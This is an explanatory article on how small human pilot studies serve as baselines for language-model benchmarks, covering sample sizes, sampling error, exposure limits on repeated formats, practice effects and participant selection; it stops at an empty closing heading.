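# Small human pilot studies as baselines for language-model benchmarks

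## What a human baseline is and why many are small

A benchmark is a standard test for AI systems. Many benchmarks test language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to answer questions and follow instructions. Many of these models now take images as well. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines a benchmark as a task plus a metric, which together represent an ability that researchers want to measure. One of its examples is GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. The ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer the problems, and the metric gives credit only for an exact match with the correct answer.

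An item is one question, puzzle or task in a benchmark, and the developers decide what counts as one. *From Rosetta to Match-Up* (Majmudar, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses puzzles from school linguistics competitions and counts each whole puzzle as one item, even if it contains several translation questions. LingOly, an earlier dataset drawn from the same British competition, counts each question separately.

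The linguistics puzzles also come in different formats, each with its own rules and layout. In the Rosetta Stone format, the solver sees phrases in an unfamiliar language, most of them with translations, and has to translate new ones. In the Match-Up format, the translations are shuffled and the solver has to pair them with the original phrases. Many benchmarks also sort their items into difficulty levels, which the developers set, for instance, by the number of moves a puzzle needs.

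A human baseline is a measurement of how well people do on a benchmark's own items, used as a reference point for model scores. Without one, a score of 60% could mean that the model is weak or that the test is hard. *The Shared Word* (van Noord and Voors, 2026) gave models 200 Dutch puzzles in which three clues point to one word. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, solved 59.2%, and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol solved 88.8%. People scored between 49.5% and 61.0% on the same puzzles, so GPT-4.1 did about as well as they did. *StateSight* (Lin, 2026) asked which faces of a folded paper cube lie opposite each other, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 without its reasoning mode scored 59.3%. Thirty adults averaged 80.8% on questions of that kind, so nearly the same score was well below the human average there.

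A human baseline depends on who is tested. In *GameWorld* (2026), a benchmark of browser games, one graduate student completed 55.3% of the tasks without preparation, and another completed 77.1% after studying the rules and practising the controls. *VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) later reported an average of 63.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol with software that let the model look again at earlier screenshots, which is better than the newcomer but worse than the practised player. "Human level" therefore needs a reference population, the group of people whose ability the baseline is supposed to represent.

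### The jobs of a pilot study

A pilot study is a small first study that researchers run to check their items and procedure or to get a rough measurement. These aims involve at least five tasks, which need very different amounts of data.

- Finding unclear items takes the least. If one careful person reads a question in a way its writer did not intend, the writer has something to fix. For *APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark of tasks from banking, consulting and law, experts who had neither written nor reviewed the tasks carried out 96 of them from scratch, a fifth of the set. The exercise turned up minor problems in the instructions, scoring rules or accompanying data of 10% of those tasks, and the developers then carried the fixes over to the rest.

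- Showing that an item can be solved takes one person who solves it, provided that a lucky guess is unlikely. Failure is much weaker evidence. Of the 200 Dutch puzzles, 43 defeated all three people who tried them, but a fourth person might know the word. The organisers of ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games with unstated rules, asked for a little more than the minimum: as Han and colleagues describe, ten people tried each game, and a game stayed in only if at least two of them finished every level on their own.

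- Showing that people beat guessing can be cheap or expensive, depending on how well they do. Someone who guesses on ten four-option questions gets eight or more right about four times in 10,000, so ten answers may be enough if people find the questions easy. If people really score 35% where guessing yields 25%, it takes well over a hundred answers to tell the two apart with any confidence. With open answers, as in the Dutch puzzles, guessing earns next to nothing and the problem hardly arises.

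- Checking that harder levels are harder for people means comparing several scores with one another, and each level needs enough answers of its own. The developers of *MANBench* (2025), a test that combines pictures and text, used a pilot to rank 1,314 questions by difficulty, and conceded that the small number of participants may have left the ranking imperfect. Participants in the pilot for *LongReasonArena* (2025), a benchmark of long reasoning problems, saw only the easiest level. Their average of 75% carries no information about the order of the levels.

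- Estimating how well people do is the most demanding job, because the figure has to hold for people who took no part and often for items that no participant saw. Lin does not claim this much even with 30 participants: the study tests whether the items make sense to people under its rules, and leaves the ability of any wider population alone.

How many people a study needs depends on its purpose. Three people may be plenty for catching badly worded questions, but their average score is an unreliable baseline for judging a model's score.

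### Why pilots stay small

Expert time is expensive. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tasks relevant to biosecurity, paid biologists $200 for each finished task and allowed up to five hours for it. *TasteVal* (2026), which measures judgement in designing AI experiments, paid each of 24 researchers for 4 to 16 hours of background reading before the task began. Some efforts are larger. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the evaluation organisation METR, used more than 800 attempts by skilled professionals, which took 2,529 hours in total, or more than a year of full-time work for one person.

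Length is a problem even when participants need no special training. One person would need about ten hours to answer all of *MANBench*, so its developers split the questions into ten parts for their main study. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a test of awareness-related abilities in language models, has 14,381 samples. Its developers picked 153 for people to answer, and even those can take up to five hours. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) wanted to compare models with children on *BabyVision*, a benchmark of simple visual puzzles, so they made a 20-question version to fit into one 45-minute class. Only adults answered all 388 questions.

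Many teams also rely on volunteers, who can reasonably be asked for an hour or two but not a week. The eight participants in the human study for *Litmus (Re)Agent* (2026), a system for predicting how models will perform in different languages, were unpaid. All eight answered five questions in the first phase, but two of the four experts in a later phase ran out of time. Seven computer science students volunteered for *LongReasonArena*, and ten graduate students volunteered for the visual reasoning benchmark in *Can MLLMs Reason Beyond Language?* (2026). In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) complain that AI research tends to take whoever is "easy to get", with graduate students as their first example. Sometimes few people are suitable. *What to Ask Next?* (2025) uses the game Turtle Soup, in which players ask questions until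 they can explain a puzzling story. The researchers wanted people with long experience of the game and recruited four.

The need for new participants also limits the size of a baseline. After several puzzles of the same kind, most people have learned what to look for, and their later answers measure practice along with ability. A baseline meant to represent newcomers therefore needs new people every few items. The ARC-AGI-3 organisers needed ten first-time players for each game, and their study involved 486 participants.

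*Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) tested each person on a single sentence with a single question, after two practice items, to prevent fatigue and learning. Ten people answered each item, for a total of 5,380 answers. This was affordable because each session lasted under two minutes and paid 30 pence, or roughly £1,600 for the whole study. The same number of answers at the rate for the biology tasks would cost over a million dollars.

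The table gives some published sizes, from the two GameWorld players to the 106 people who tried AI GameStore, another collection of browser games.

| Source | People | What they answered |
|---|---|---|
| *GameWorld* | 2 | all 170 game tasks each |
| *What to Ask Next?* | 4 | all 400 Chinese scenarios |
| *LongReasonArena* | 7 | 20 questions in total |
| *Litmus (Re)Agent* | 8 | 5 questions each in the first phase |
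| van Noord and Voors | 9 | 20, 40 or 200 puzzles each |
| *Can MLLMs Reason Beyond Language?* | 10 | questions matched to their own strengths |
| Chen and colleagues | 16 | all 388 questions each (adults) |
| *TasteVal* | 24 | at least two people per task |
| Lin | 30 | the same 60 questions each |
| *AwarenessBench* | 36 | 153 selected questions |
| AI GameStore, in Han and colleagues | 106 | 10 games each, two minutes per game |

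### How many benchmarks have a human baseline

Most benchmark papers have no human baseline. The best count comes from Bean and colleagues, who started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences (ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS for 2018 to 2024, and ACL, NAACL and EMNLP for 2020 to 2024). They searched titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model", which left 2,189 papers. GPT-4o mini screened these down to 522, and 29 expert reviewers read those and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. In a check on 50 papers, GPT-4o mini wrongly excluded one of the nine that belonged in the review.

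The reviewers recorded whether each paper presents a human baseline on the task, and counted 146 that do and 305 that do not. These counts add up to 451, six more than the number of papers in the review, and the published share of 32.4% is 146 out of 451. Pairs of reviewers also coded a random subset of papers independently, and they agreed on this question about 80% of the time. The share is therefore precise enough only to be called roughly a third. It leaves out benchmarks that companies release without a conference paper, and because the question was yes or no, a baseline from two students counts the same as one from five hundred people. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when they compared results.

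### Sampling error, in people and in items

Uncertainty estimates matter more as a study gets smaller. A handful of participants is a sample from a larger group, and their average will differ from the group's because of who happened to take part. This chance difference is called sampling error. Two of the participants in van Noord and Voors' study answered all 200 Dutch puzzles; one solved 49.5% and the other 61.0%. If the team had found only one of them, the baseline could have been either figure, and GPT-4.1 would have scored well above the first or slightly below the second.

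Sampling error is usually expressed as a 95% interval, a range computed by a method that captures the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. GPT-5.5 answered 178 of the 300 cube questions correctly (59.3%), and Lin gives an interval of 53.7% to 64.7%. If the model had answered six of ten questions correctly, its score would be about the same, but the same method would give a range from about 31% to 83%. The interval accounts only for chance. Testing a hundred graduate students instead of ten would narrow it, but the result would still describe only graduate students.

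Bean and colleagues point out that a benchmark's items are also a sample, in effect drawn from a much larger set of possible items, and that a different draw could have been easier or harder. A baseline therefore has two sources of sampling error, the people and the items, and published intervals often account for only one. Van Noord and Voors compute intervals for the models' scores by repeatedly redrawing from their 200 puzzles, which indicates how far a score might move with other puzzles of the same sort. Lin computes the human intervals from the scores of the 30 participants, which indicates how far the average might move with other people. Because those participants saw 20 cube questions while the models saw 300, Lin describes the gap between their scores but does not test it for statistical significance.

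A human baseline can be skewed by which people were tested or which items they were given, and adding more of one doesn't correct for a poor sample of the other. For example, the two GameWorld players made 340 attempts between them, but their results could still be unrepresentative if the two were unusual players.

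## Choosing the items and limiting how often each person sees a format

One way to keep a pilot small is to use a single item from each difficulty level of each format and collect answers from a few people per item. This plan also sets an exposure limit, a cap on how many items of one format each participant sees, to keep practice from raising the scores.

No published pilot appears to follow this plan in every detail. The closest is *Evaluating SAT Solver Metrics as Predictors of Human-Perceived Nonogram Difficulty* (He, Ju and colleagues, 2026), which doesn't involve language models. It tested whether puzzles that take a computer program more effort also feel harder to people. Nonograms are logic puzzles in which the numbers beside each row and column of a grid give the lengths of the runs of cells to fill in. The researchers chose six, two at each of three difficulty levels, and gave three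 to each of 67 students. Every student got a different selection or a different order. The plan described here has one item per level instead of two, far fewer people, and several formats instead of one.

### Picking one item for each level

A single item has to represent its whole level, so how researchers choose it matters. He and colleagues generated 1,000 random nonograms on a 10 by 10 grid, each with half its cells filled and exactly one solution. They ran a solver program on each puzzle and counted its conflicts, the points at which a partial solution broke one of the rules. They chose the two puzzles with the fewest conflicts, two near the median, and the two with the most after excluding the top 5%. Keeping grid size and density the same reduced other differences between the puzzles, and excluding the top 5% removed extreme cases.

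These levels still did not match people's experience. The rank correlation between the students' ratings of the six puzzles and the conflict counts was zero. Six puzzles are too few to settle the matter, since only near-perfect agreement would have reached statistical significance. Still, the pilot has to measure how hard people find each puzzle, because a level defined by solver effort or number of moves may not reflect it.

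Earlier human results are a better guide where they exist. Majmudar and colleagues took their puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, which publishes entrants' average score on each puzzle. Entrants did worse on the higher-level puzzles in all four topic groups. In morphology, the study of word structure, they averaged 76.5% on the easier puzzles and 39.5% on the harder ones. The team also tried to keep the topics the same in both stages, and did so for three of the four groups. There were no suitable harder puzzles on syntax and semantics alone, so the second stage used puzzles that also involved morphology. A difference between the stages in that group could therefore come from the level or the topic.

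Developers can also leave the final choice to a fixed rule. In *RoTA-Bench*, where the solver turns a three-dimensional object until its silhouette matches a target, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2026) sorted 642 eligible tasks by the length of the shortest solution their search had found and gave each length its proportional share of 100 test places. They then selected the tasks within each length by applying a formula to the task identifiers. A rule like this stops developers from choosing, perhaps without noticing, the item that looks most typical or the one that their favourite model gets wrong. It works just as well when there is only one place per level, but developers can't learn from a single item how much the items at that level vary, however many people answer it.

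### A worked example with 15 items

For example, a hypothetical benchmark might have three formats, A, B and C, with five difficulty levels each. Choosing one item per level in each format gives 15 items, A1 to C5, and collecting three answers per item gives 45 answers.

One format is enough to calculate the number of volunteers. With L levels and k answers per item, the format needs L × k answers, which is 15 here. Each volunteer may see at most c items of a format, and so can supply at most c of those answers. The pilot therefore needs L × k / c volunteers, rounded up.

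- If c is 1, the pilot needs 15 volunteers, who answer three items each.
- If c is 2, the formula gives 7.5, so the pilot needs eight. Seven of them answer six items and the eighth answers three.
- With no limit, c is in effect 5, because nobody answers the same item twice. Three volunteers then answer all 15 items.

The number of formats does not appear in the formula because every volunteer can contribute to every format, but extra formats make each session longer. *TextGames* (Hudi, Winata and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of eight text puzzle games at three levels. A pilot with one puzzle per game at each level, three answers per puzzle and a limit of one puzzle per game for each person would need only nine volunteers, but each would have to play all eight games. Hudi and colleagues asked each of their participants for two or three sessions. If nobody will do more than three puzzles,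 the pilot needs 24 people rather than nine to collect its 72 answers.

For the 15-item example with a limit of one item per format, a simple rota assigns each volunteer a starting level, r. The volunteer gets format A at level r, format B at r + 1 and format C at r + 2, going back to level 1 after level 5. Three volunteers share each starting level and take their items in different orders.

| Starting level | First volunteer | Second volunteer | Third volunteer |
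|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1, B2, C3 | B2, C3, A1 | C3, A1, B2 |
| 2 | A2, B3, C4 | B3, C4, A2 | C4, A2, B3 |
| 3 | A3, B4, C5 | B4, C5, A3 | C5, A3, B4 |
| 4 | A4, B5, C1 | B5, C1, A4 | C1, A4, B5 |
| 5 | A5, B1, C2 | B1, C2, A5 | C2, A5, B1 |

Each of the 15 items appears three times, once as someone's first item, once as someone's second and once as someone's third, so any nervousness at the start or tiredness at the end affects them all about equally.

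Random assignment would do much worse with so few people. If each of the 15 volunteers drew a level at random in each format, only about a quarter of the items would get exactly three answers, and in roughly 43% of such pilots at least one item would get none. He and colleagues had a mild form of this problem. There are 120 ways to choose three of six puzzles and put them in order, and each student received a different one. Only 67 of the 120 were used, so some puzzles had 28 attempts and others had up to 43, while an even split would have given each puzzle 33 or 34.

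A weakness of the rota in the table is that the three volunteers in each row answer the same three items, which nobody else answers. If the volunteers in the first row do badly on A1, B2 and C3, we cannot tell from the scores whether the items are hard or the volunteers are weak.

To fix that, the first volunteer in each row can still go up one level at each step from A to B to C, while the second goes up two and the third goes up three. In the first row, the first volunteer then gets A1, B2, C3, the second gets B3, C5, A1, and the third gets C2, A1, B4. Every item still gets three answers, one in each position. No two volunteers now share more than one item, but chains of shared items connect all 15 people, and a statistical model can use those connections. In the nonogram study, each student rated only three of the six puzzles, and He and colleagues combined the ratings with a Bradley-Terry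 model, which turns many partial comparisons into one ranking. Forty-five answers would support only a very rough version of this analysis.

### How much people gain from practice

An exposure limit is worthwhile only if practice makes a real difference to scores. Sommer and Arendasy (2025) review psychological research on repeated testing in *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation*. They report average gains of 0.37 to 0.42 standard deviations when the second test is identical to the first, and 0.22 to 0.23 when it is a different version. A gain of 0.4 standard deviations would lift an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 66th.

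The review also reports that people often improve almost as much on a second test that differs only on the surface as they do on an identical one. This matters for puzzle benchmarks because many developers generate items with a program that keeps the rules and changes the numbers or positions. These items may look new to a participant but still reward the same method.

These figures come from whole tests, and people presumably learn less from one earlier puzzle than from a whole test. But the gains are larger when little time passes between the two tests, and in a pilot the next item follows at once. The gains also shrink with repetition. According to *The Impact of Situational Test Anxiety on Retest Effects*, an analysis by Scharfen and colleagues found that scores on a wide range of tests rose up to the third sitting and then seemed to level off.

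Sommer and Arendasy discuss one prominent explanation, in which people try different methods and gradually settle on those that work. They do this best on fairly easy items, which they would solve at least 70% of the time, because they then have attention to spare. More able people would therefore gain more, since more of the items are easy for them. If this explanation is right, people can learn with little or no feedback, so withholding the answers in a pilot would not prevent learning. Starting a volunteer at level 1 and moving up would also train them well for level 5, because they would get the easy items first.

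Researchers have also looked for learning within a single test, often with matrix puzzles, in which the solver finds the rules behind a grid of figures and fills in the missing one. *An Analysis of Individual Differences in Within-Test Practice Effects in Progressive Matrices* (Lozano, Embretson and Revuelta, 2025) analysed the answers of 765 military recruits to 34 such puzzles, using a model that lets the benefit of practice differ from person to person. *Individual Differences in Strategy and the Item-Position Effect in Reasoning Ability Measures* (von Gugelberg and Troche, 2025) tracked the eye movements of 210 people during a well-known matrix test. Changes in strategy during the test were correlated with the item-position effect, which is the influence of an item's place in the sequence on how people answer it, but not with reasoning ability. A late item in a long session therefore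 partly tests how quickly someone picks up the rules, as *Individual Differences in Problem-Solving Behavior in Reasoning Tests* also argues.

*Online library learning in human visual puzzle solving* (Zhao, Sansone and colleagues, 2026) shows carry-over particularly clearly. Thirty people rebuilt 14 patterns from simple shapes, in a fixed order of increasing difficulty. They could save any intermediate piece and reuse it later. Saved pieces accounted for 21% of the steps in the first puzzle and 87% in the last. People got 92.4% of the patterns right.

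Zhao and colleagues also gave the 14 patterns to search programs. Versions that started from scratch each time solved only the first six within their computing budget, while those that kept their earlier solutions solved all 14. Comparing people who have worked through a series of items in one format with a model that is given each item separately would create some of the same mismatch. The effect is probably smaller elsewhere, since these patterns were designed to encourage reuse and the interface had a button for it.

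Not every task shows learning. In *Gaze-controlled segmentation improves object recognition accuracy in simulated phosphene vision* (2025), people tried to recognise objects through a simulation of the dots of light a visual prosthesis might produce. Their success changed little over the session. For someone with a 50% success rate, the estimated gain was about three percentage points per ten trials (95% interval from −1 to +6). However, all participants saw the images in the same order, and harder images late in the session could have hidden some learning, so the researchers drew no conclusion about it.

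### What the limit removes and what it costs

An invented example shows how practice can affect a pilot's results. Newcomers to a format solve 80% of items at level 1, and their success rate falls by 15 percentage points per level, to 20% at level 5. Each earlier item in the same format raises a person's chance of success by five percentage points.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
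|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One item per person | 80% | 65% | 50% | 35% | 20% |
| Everyone climbs from level 1 to level 5 | 80% | 70% | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| Everyone takes all five, in rotated order | 90% | 75% | 60% | 45% | 30% |

When everyone works from the easiest level to the hardest, the gap in scores between those two levels shrinks from 60 points to 40, so difficulty seems to rise less steeply than it does. Rotating the order restores the gap, but each item then comes after two others on average, so every score is ten points higher than a newcomer's would be. Only limiting each person to one item per format gives newcomers' scores.

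Those are also the scores to compare with those of a model that starts each item in a new conversation and keeps nothing from the previous one. Han and colleagues note that the ARC-AGI-3 baseline also counts only first-time players.

The drawback of a limit is that different people answer each level of a format, so a level can look hard only because its three volunteers were weak. For example, all five levels might be equally hard, while half of the possible volunteers solve 80% of the items and the other half solve 40%. Each level then has a one in eight chance of getting three of the weaker volunteers, and the chance that this happens to at least one of the five levels is 49%. In about half of such pilots, some level therefore has an expected score of 40% when the true average is 60%. With no limit, the same three people answer every level, so a weak trio lowers all five scores without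 making one level look worse than the rest.

RoTA-Bench found large differences between people working on the same tasks. The four participants who did the first block of 20 tasks needed an average of 13.05, 16.50, 18.85 and 23.15 rotations per task. Averaged over four people each, the first block took 17.9 rotations per task and the second took 15.3. One participant in the second block needed only 11.90, so comparing just that person with the first-block participant who needed the most would make the first block seem about twice as hard.

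When nearly everyone can solve the items, it hardly matters who gets which level, and practice has little room to raise scores. In *Children's Intelligence Tests Pose Challenges for MLLMs?* (2026), at least 30 young adults answered each task at each level, and the lowest accuracy for any task and level was 93%. Participants said some of their errors were accidental clicks.

Limiting each person to two items per format is a reasonable compromise for the 15-item example. In each format, five of the eight volunteers each take one pair of levels: 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, 4 and 5, or 5 and 1. The sixth takes levels 1 and 3, the seventh takes 2 and 4, and the eighth answers only level 5. Every level then gets three answers, and seven people see two levels, so the researchers can check whether the same person does worse on the harder one. Nobody has seen more than one earlier item of the format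 when they answer, and if about half of the volunteers take their harder item first, the benefit of that earlier item is not limited to the higher levels.

If the score is supposed to describe newcomers, it is best for each person to see a format only once. If the main question is whether the levels are in the right order, it is more useful to test the same people at several levels, in rotated order, even though they will get some practice with the format.

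A few questions about experience help in either case. He and colleagues combined the students' answers about their puzzle habits and skills into one expertise score, and students with higher scores solved the nonograms faster (rank correlation of −0.54 between score and solving time). Similar questions could show that all three people at a puzzling level were beginners.

### Studies with one trial per person

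The strictest limit is one item per person in the whole study, which *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* used to collect its 5,380 answers. One of its sentences is "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", and the question is whether the man hunted the deer. Many readers say yes because they first take "the deer" as the object of "hunted". After being misled by one such sentence, a person may read the next more suspiciously, which could spoil the measurement. Participants saw each sentence one word at a time, at half a second per word, and had five seconds to answer the question. On average, they got 28.3% of the difficult sentences right.

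Each difficult sentence also had an easier version with nearly the same content, such as "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted", and each person saw only one of the two. The researchers took a similar precaution with the models by keeping the structures under test out of the worked examples in the prompts.

Duan, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *HLB*, used a limit closer to the one in the pilot plan. To compare how people and language models use language, they adapted ten psychology experiments, including one that tests whether people link the sound of a made-up word to a shape. Each participant did one trial of each experiment, in random order, in a session of about eight minutes. In the formula, this means ten formats and a c of 1. Some of the instructions included examples, which the team made unlike the real items so that they would not influence the answers. The models also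 did one trial at a time, so that no earlier trial could affect the next.

After checks on language background, attention and effort, 1,905 of the 2,205 participants remained, so each experiment had about 1,900 answers to divide among its items. The sound and shape experiment averaged 96 answers per item, which implies about 20 items, and an experiment on word length averaged 24, which implies about 80. A pilot in which 15 volunteers each see a format once gets only 15 answers per format, enough for five items with three answers each.

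### Longer blocks of the same format

Most studies show each person many more items of the same kind. In Lin's study, every participant answered 20 questions on each of three tasks. In *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (2026), a session could include up to 75 problems in which people had to infer a rule from examples. The researchers let each person take part only once, so every problem was new to the participants, but the format was familiar after the first few.

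RoTA-Bench has an intermediate design. Its 100 test tasks form five blocks of 20 in a fixed order. Twenty undergraduates took one block each, so four people attempted each task. The volunteer formula also gives 20 people (100 × 4 / 20) when the 100 items replace the five levels. At one task per person, the study would have needed 400 people.

Ma and colleagues gave the participants no practice trials and no extra instruction. Participants saw the same views and record of earlier moves as the models, and chose from the same rotations. All 400 of their attempts succeeded, while GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of the models, solved 17% of the tasks. Practice cannot explain that gap, because every participant solved their first task. It could still have affected how efficiently people worked. The average of 16.22 rotations per task includes people's 20th tasks as well as their first, and since everyone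 in a block took the tasks in the same order, nobody can separate the effect of practice from differences in task difficulty. Reversing the order for two of the four people in each block would have helped separate them without adding any trials.

The Dutch word puzzles allow a rough comparison between short and long sessions. In the study by van Noord and Voors, seven people answered 20 or 40 puzzles each and together solved 51.5%. The two who answered all 200 averaged 55.3%. The difference between the two groups is smaller than the difference between those two people, so it isn't evidence of a practice effect. Solving these puzzles depends largely on knowing the right words, so practice may help less than it does in puzzles with rules to discover.

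Some researchers deliberately train participants before testing them. *MentisOculi* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles that call for mental imagery, began its human test with seven practice trials and showed the correct response for the first two. People then worked through blocks of ten puzzles, with at most 30 seconds per puzzle. Every block mixed easy and hard puzzles, so the hardest did not all come when people had the most practice or were the most tired. Practice makes it less likely that initial trouble with the controls will count as a failure of reasoning. However, the resulting baseline describes people who know the format, and researchers should say so when they compare it with a model that has seen no examples.

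He and colleagues showed their students a two-minute video and let them try one warm-up nonogram, which did not count. A pilot with an exposure limit can borrow part of this idea by using a warm-up item that teaches only the buttons and the answer format, such as a trivial puzzle, so that the first real item is still new. A full warm-up puzzle of the same kind would use up one of the exposures the limit allows.

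### Two versions of the same puzzle

Limiting how often each person sees a format is not enough when items in different formats share content. Majmudar and colleagues converted Rosetta Stone translation puzzles into Match-Up pairing puzzles. The Match-Up version includes the phrases to be translated in the Rosetta Stone version, along with their translations. A person who had solved one version would have a large advantage on the other.

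The study used 16 pairs of puzzles, two for each topic and stage. The two solvers were high-school students with experience in linguistics competitions. For each topic and stage, each solver got the Rosetta Stone version of one pair and the Match-Up version of the other, so neither saw both versions of a puzzle. The researchers did not tell them that the Match-Up puzzles came from existing Rosetta Stone puzzles.

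With two solvers, this arrangement leaves one answer for each version. That can be enough to show that the converted puzzles are solvable, which was the study's stated aim, but it is weak evidence about their difficulty. At the harder stage, the solvers averaged 50% on the Match-Up puzzles in two of the four topic groups. Each of those averages covers two puzzles with one solver each, and solvers tended to get a Match-Up puzzle either entirely right or entirely wrong, so a single failed puzzle could account for the whole drop. On the original Rosetta Stone puzzles, the two students averaged slightly higher at the harder stage (93.6%) than at the easier one (90.8%), although the competition's entrants had found the harder puzzles much more difficult.

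*An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) used a larger version of the same precaution. The study compared how well people and models solve problems with how well they grade solutions, and someone who has solved a problem is no longer a neutral judge of other solutions to it. The researchers divided 60 problems into four sets of 15. Each participant did one solving task and three kinds of grading task, with three problems per task. Each task drew its problems from a different set, so no participant saw a problem twice. Four versions of the test rotated the sets so that every set was used for every task. Half of the participants solved first and the other half graded first.

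## Choosing the participants and matching their test to the model's

A human score reflects who took the test and under what conditions. Researchers therefore have to decide whom the score should represent, then give participants from that group a test similar enough to the model's that the two scores can be compared.

### Whom the baseline represents

Claims about people in general need a sample of the general public. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a proposal for comparing AI systems with people, recommends a large and demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. A model that beats the average of such a sample does better than a typical adult with at least that much schooling. A small pilot cannot support this claim because its sample may leave out whole groups. For example, if a fifth of adults are over 65, a random sample of ten has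 about a one in nine chance of including none of them.

A small sample can represent a narrow group more easily than a broad one. *GAIN* (2026) tests whether models keep to a rule when it conflicts with a goal. Its developers recruited people aged 23 or older with work experience, and excluded students and full-time homemakers. Seven people judged each of the 1,200 scenarios. The baseline supports comparisons only with working adults.

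Specialists are the right participants if the question is whether a model matches the people who do the work, but "expert" is loosely defined. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's list of published human scores has two for GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. One group of PhD-level experts scored 81.2% and another 69.7%. A paper could report a model that scored 75% as above or below expert level, depending on which group it cited.

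Results from a student sample support claims only about similar students. The authors can take the test themselves to check that the items work, but they already know the intended rules, so their scores are weak evidence of how newcomers would perform.

A study can also test several groups, as *AwarenessBench* did with 12 high-school students, 12 PhD students and 12 IT engineers. Separate averages for such groups are more informative than one overall average, since no real population consists of those three groups in equal parts. With only 12 people per group, though, the study could reliably detect only large differences between them.

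### Volunteers and their motivation

The people who agree to take part often differ from those who don't. For *CaTS-Bench* (2025), which tests how well models understand data that change over time, researchers invited university students through academic networks to answer 10 to 14 multiple-choice questions without pay. People who enjoy reading graphs are probably more likely to accept, and people who find the questions hard are more likely to give up halfway. Both tendencies raise the average score. Researchers can at least record how many people they invited, how many started and how many finished.

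A sample with a narrow age range can bias the baseline in either direction. Young adults tend to do well on unfamiliar puzzles, while vocabulary keeps growing for decades, so a student sample may overstate how well the public does on puzzles and understate how well it does on vocabulary questions.

Websites that recruit paid participants offer a wider range of ages and education, but people still choose which studies to join, and many are practised test-takers. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,500 people on Prolific, one of the best-known of these sites. The sample resembled the site's active users in most respects, but it underrepresented people who had completed fewer than 100 studies.

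Low motivation has the opposite effect and makes people look less able than they are. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, compares this to testing a model with a poor prompt. For full credit, a report must describe how the researchers motivated participants and how long people spent on a typical question. *GAIN* included dummy scenarios that told people which answer to choose. These catch people who do not read the questions but miss those who read a hard puzzle carefully and give up after 20 seconds.

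### A few strong participants as a target

Researchers who only want a high human score as a target for models can get one from a few strong participants. If one person solves 90% of the items unaided, a model that solves 70% has not matched the best that people can do. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab lists two individual scores for MATH, a set of competition problems: 90% for a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad and 40% for a computer science PhD student.

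But a model that scores above the mark has beaten only those participants, and other people might still do better. The best of five students drawn at random from a large group will, on average, be at about the 83rd percentile of that group, and has only a 5% chance of being in its top 1%.

A short test adds luck to the scores. If five people would each solve 60% of such items in the long run and each takes ten, the highest of their five scores will average about 77%. This target is higher than any of them could reach reliably.

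### Rescaling scores from narrow samples

Romero and colleagues, who criticise the use of convenience samples, propose adjusting human test scores to represent the world's population. They took text-only questions from five sources, including the international school tests PISA and TIMSS and a public collection of reasoning tests called ICAR. For each question, they gave a language model the correct answer, a description of the people who had taken the test, and the share who had answered correctly. The model then estimated the share of the world's population that would answer correctly, allowing for factors such as age, schooling and language.

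The researchers convert this share, p, into a difficulty level, −log(p), where the base of the logarithm sets how much harder each level is than the one below. With base 10, a tenth as many people succeed at each further level, so a question that one person in 100 could answer is at level 2. The appropriate base varied widely between abilities. It was about 32 for questions whose main demand was the volume of material and about 5 for knowledge. For comprehension it was close to 1, so questions rated as more demanding were hardly any harder for people.

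Nobody knows the world's true success rates, so Romero and colleagues tested the method on the smaller problem of estimating a full sample's results from those of one subgroup, such as its younger members. On ICAR, the estimates were off by three to four percentage points on average, compared with about seven for the unadjusted subgroup scores. On TIMSS, the errors were 12 to 16 points. The TIMSS estimates had a correlation of roughly 0.5 to 0.7 with the full sample's success rates, compared with about 0.83 for the unadjusted scores, so the adjustment made the ranking of questions by difficulty less accurate. Romero and colleagues also warn that the language models have Western biases.

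The method is of little help in a small pilot because it takes the observed success rate as given. If two of three students solve an item, the method starts from 67%, and its adjustment can't remove the chance error in that figure.

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to place models on a scale of human expertise. It started from a method by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind that estimates model ability and benchmark difficulty together, so that models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. The lab then added groups of people, treating each group as another model.

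| Group | Estimated ability |
|---|---|
| Average humans | 0.55 |
| Skilled generalists | 1.54 |
| Domain experts | 2.54 |
| Committees of domain experts | 2.97 |
| Top performers | 4.53 |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 2.54, the same as the domain experts. The strongest model in the database, OpenAI's GPT-5, scored 2.81.

Most of the human groups have only two to four results. In the lab's list of technical and scientific baselines, the top performers have two results, one from the Olympiad medallist and one from the top player on another benchmark. Skilled generalists have four, including the PhD student's 40%.

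The ranking of the groups also depends on which benchmarks the lab includes. The lab removed eight of the 38 because people and models struggle with different things on them. With all 38, average humans ranked above the experts. The average humans had mostly taken common-sense tests, which people find easy and models have historically found hard, while the skilled generalists and experts had mostly taken difficult science tests. To solve this problem, the lab needs scores from the same kinds of people on both easy and hard tests, not just more people per test.

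### Matching the test conditions

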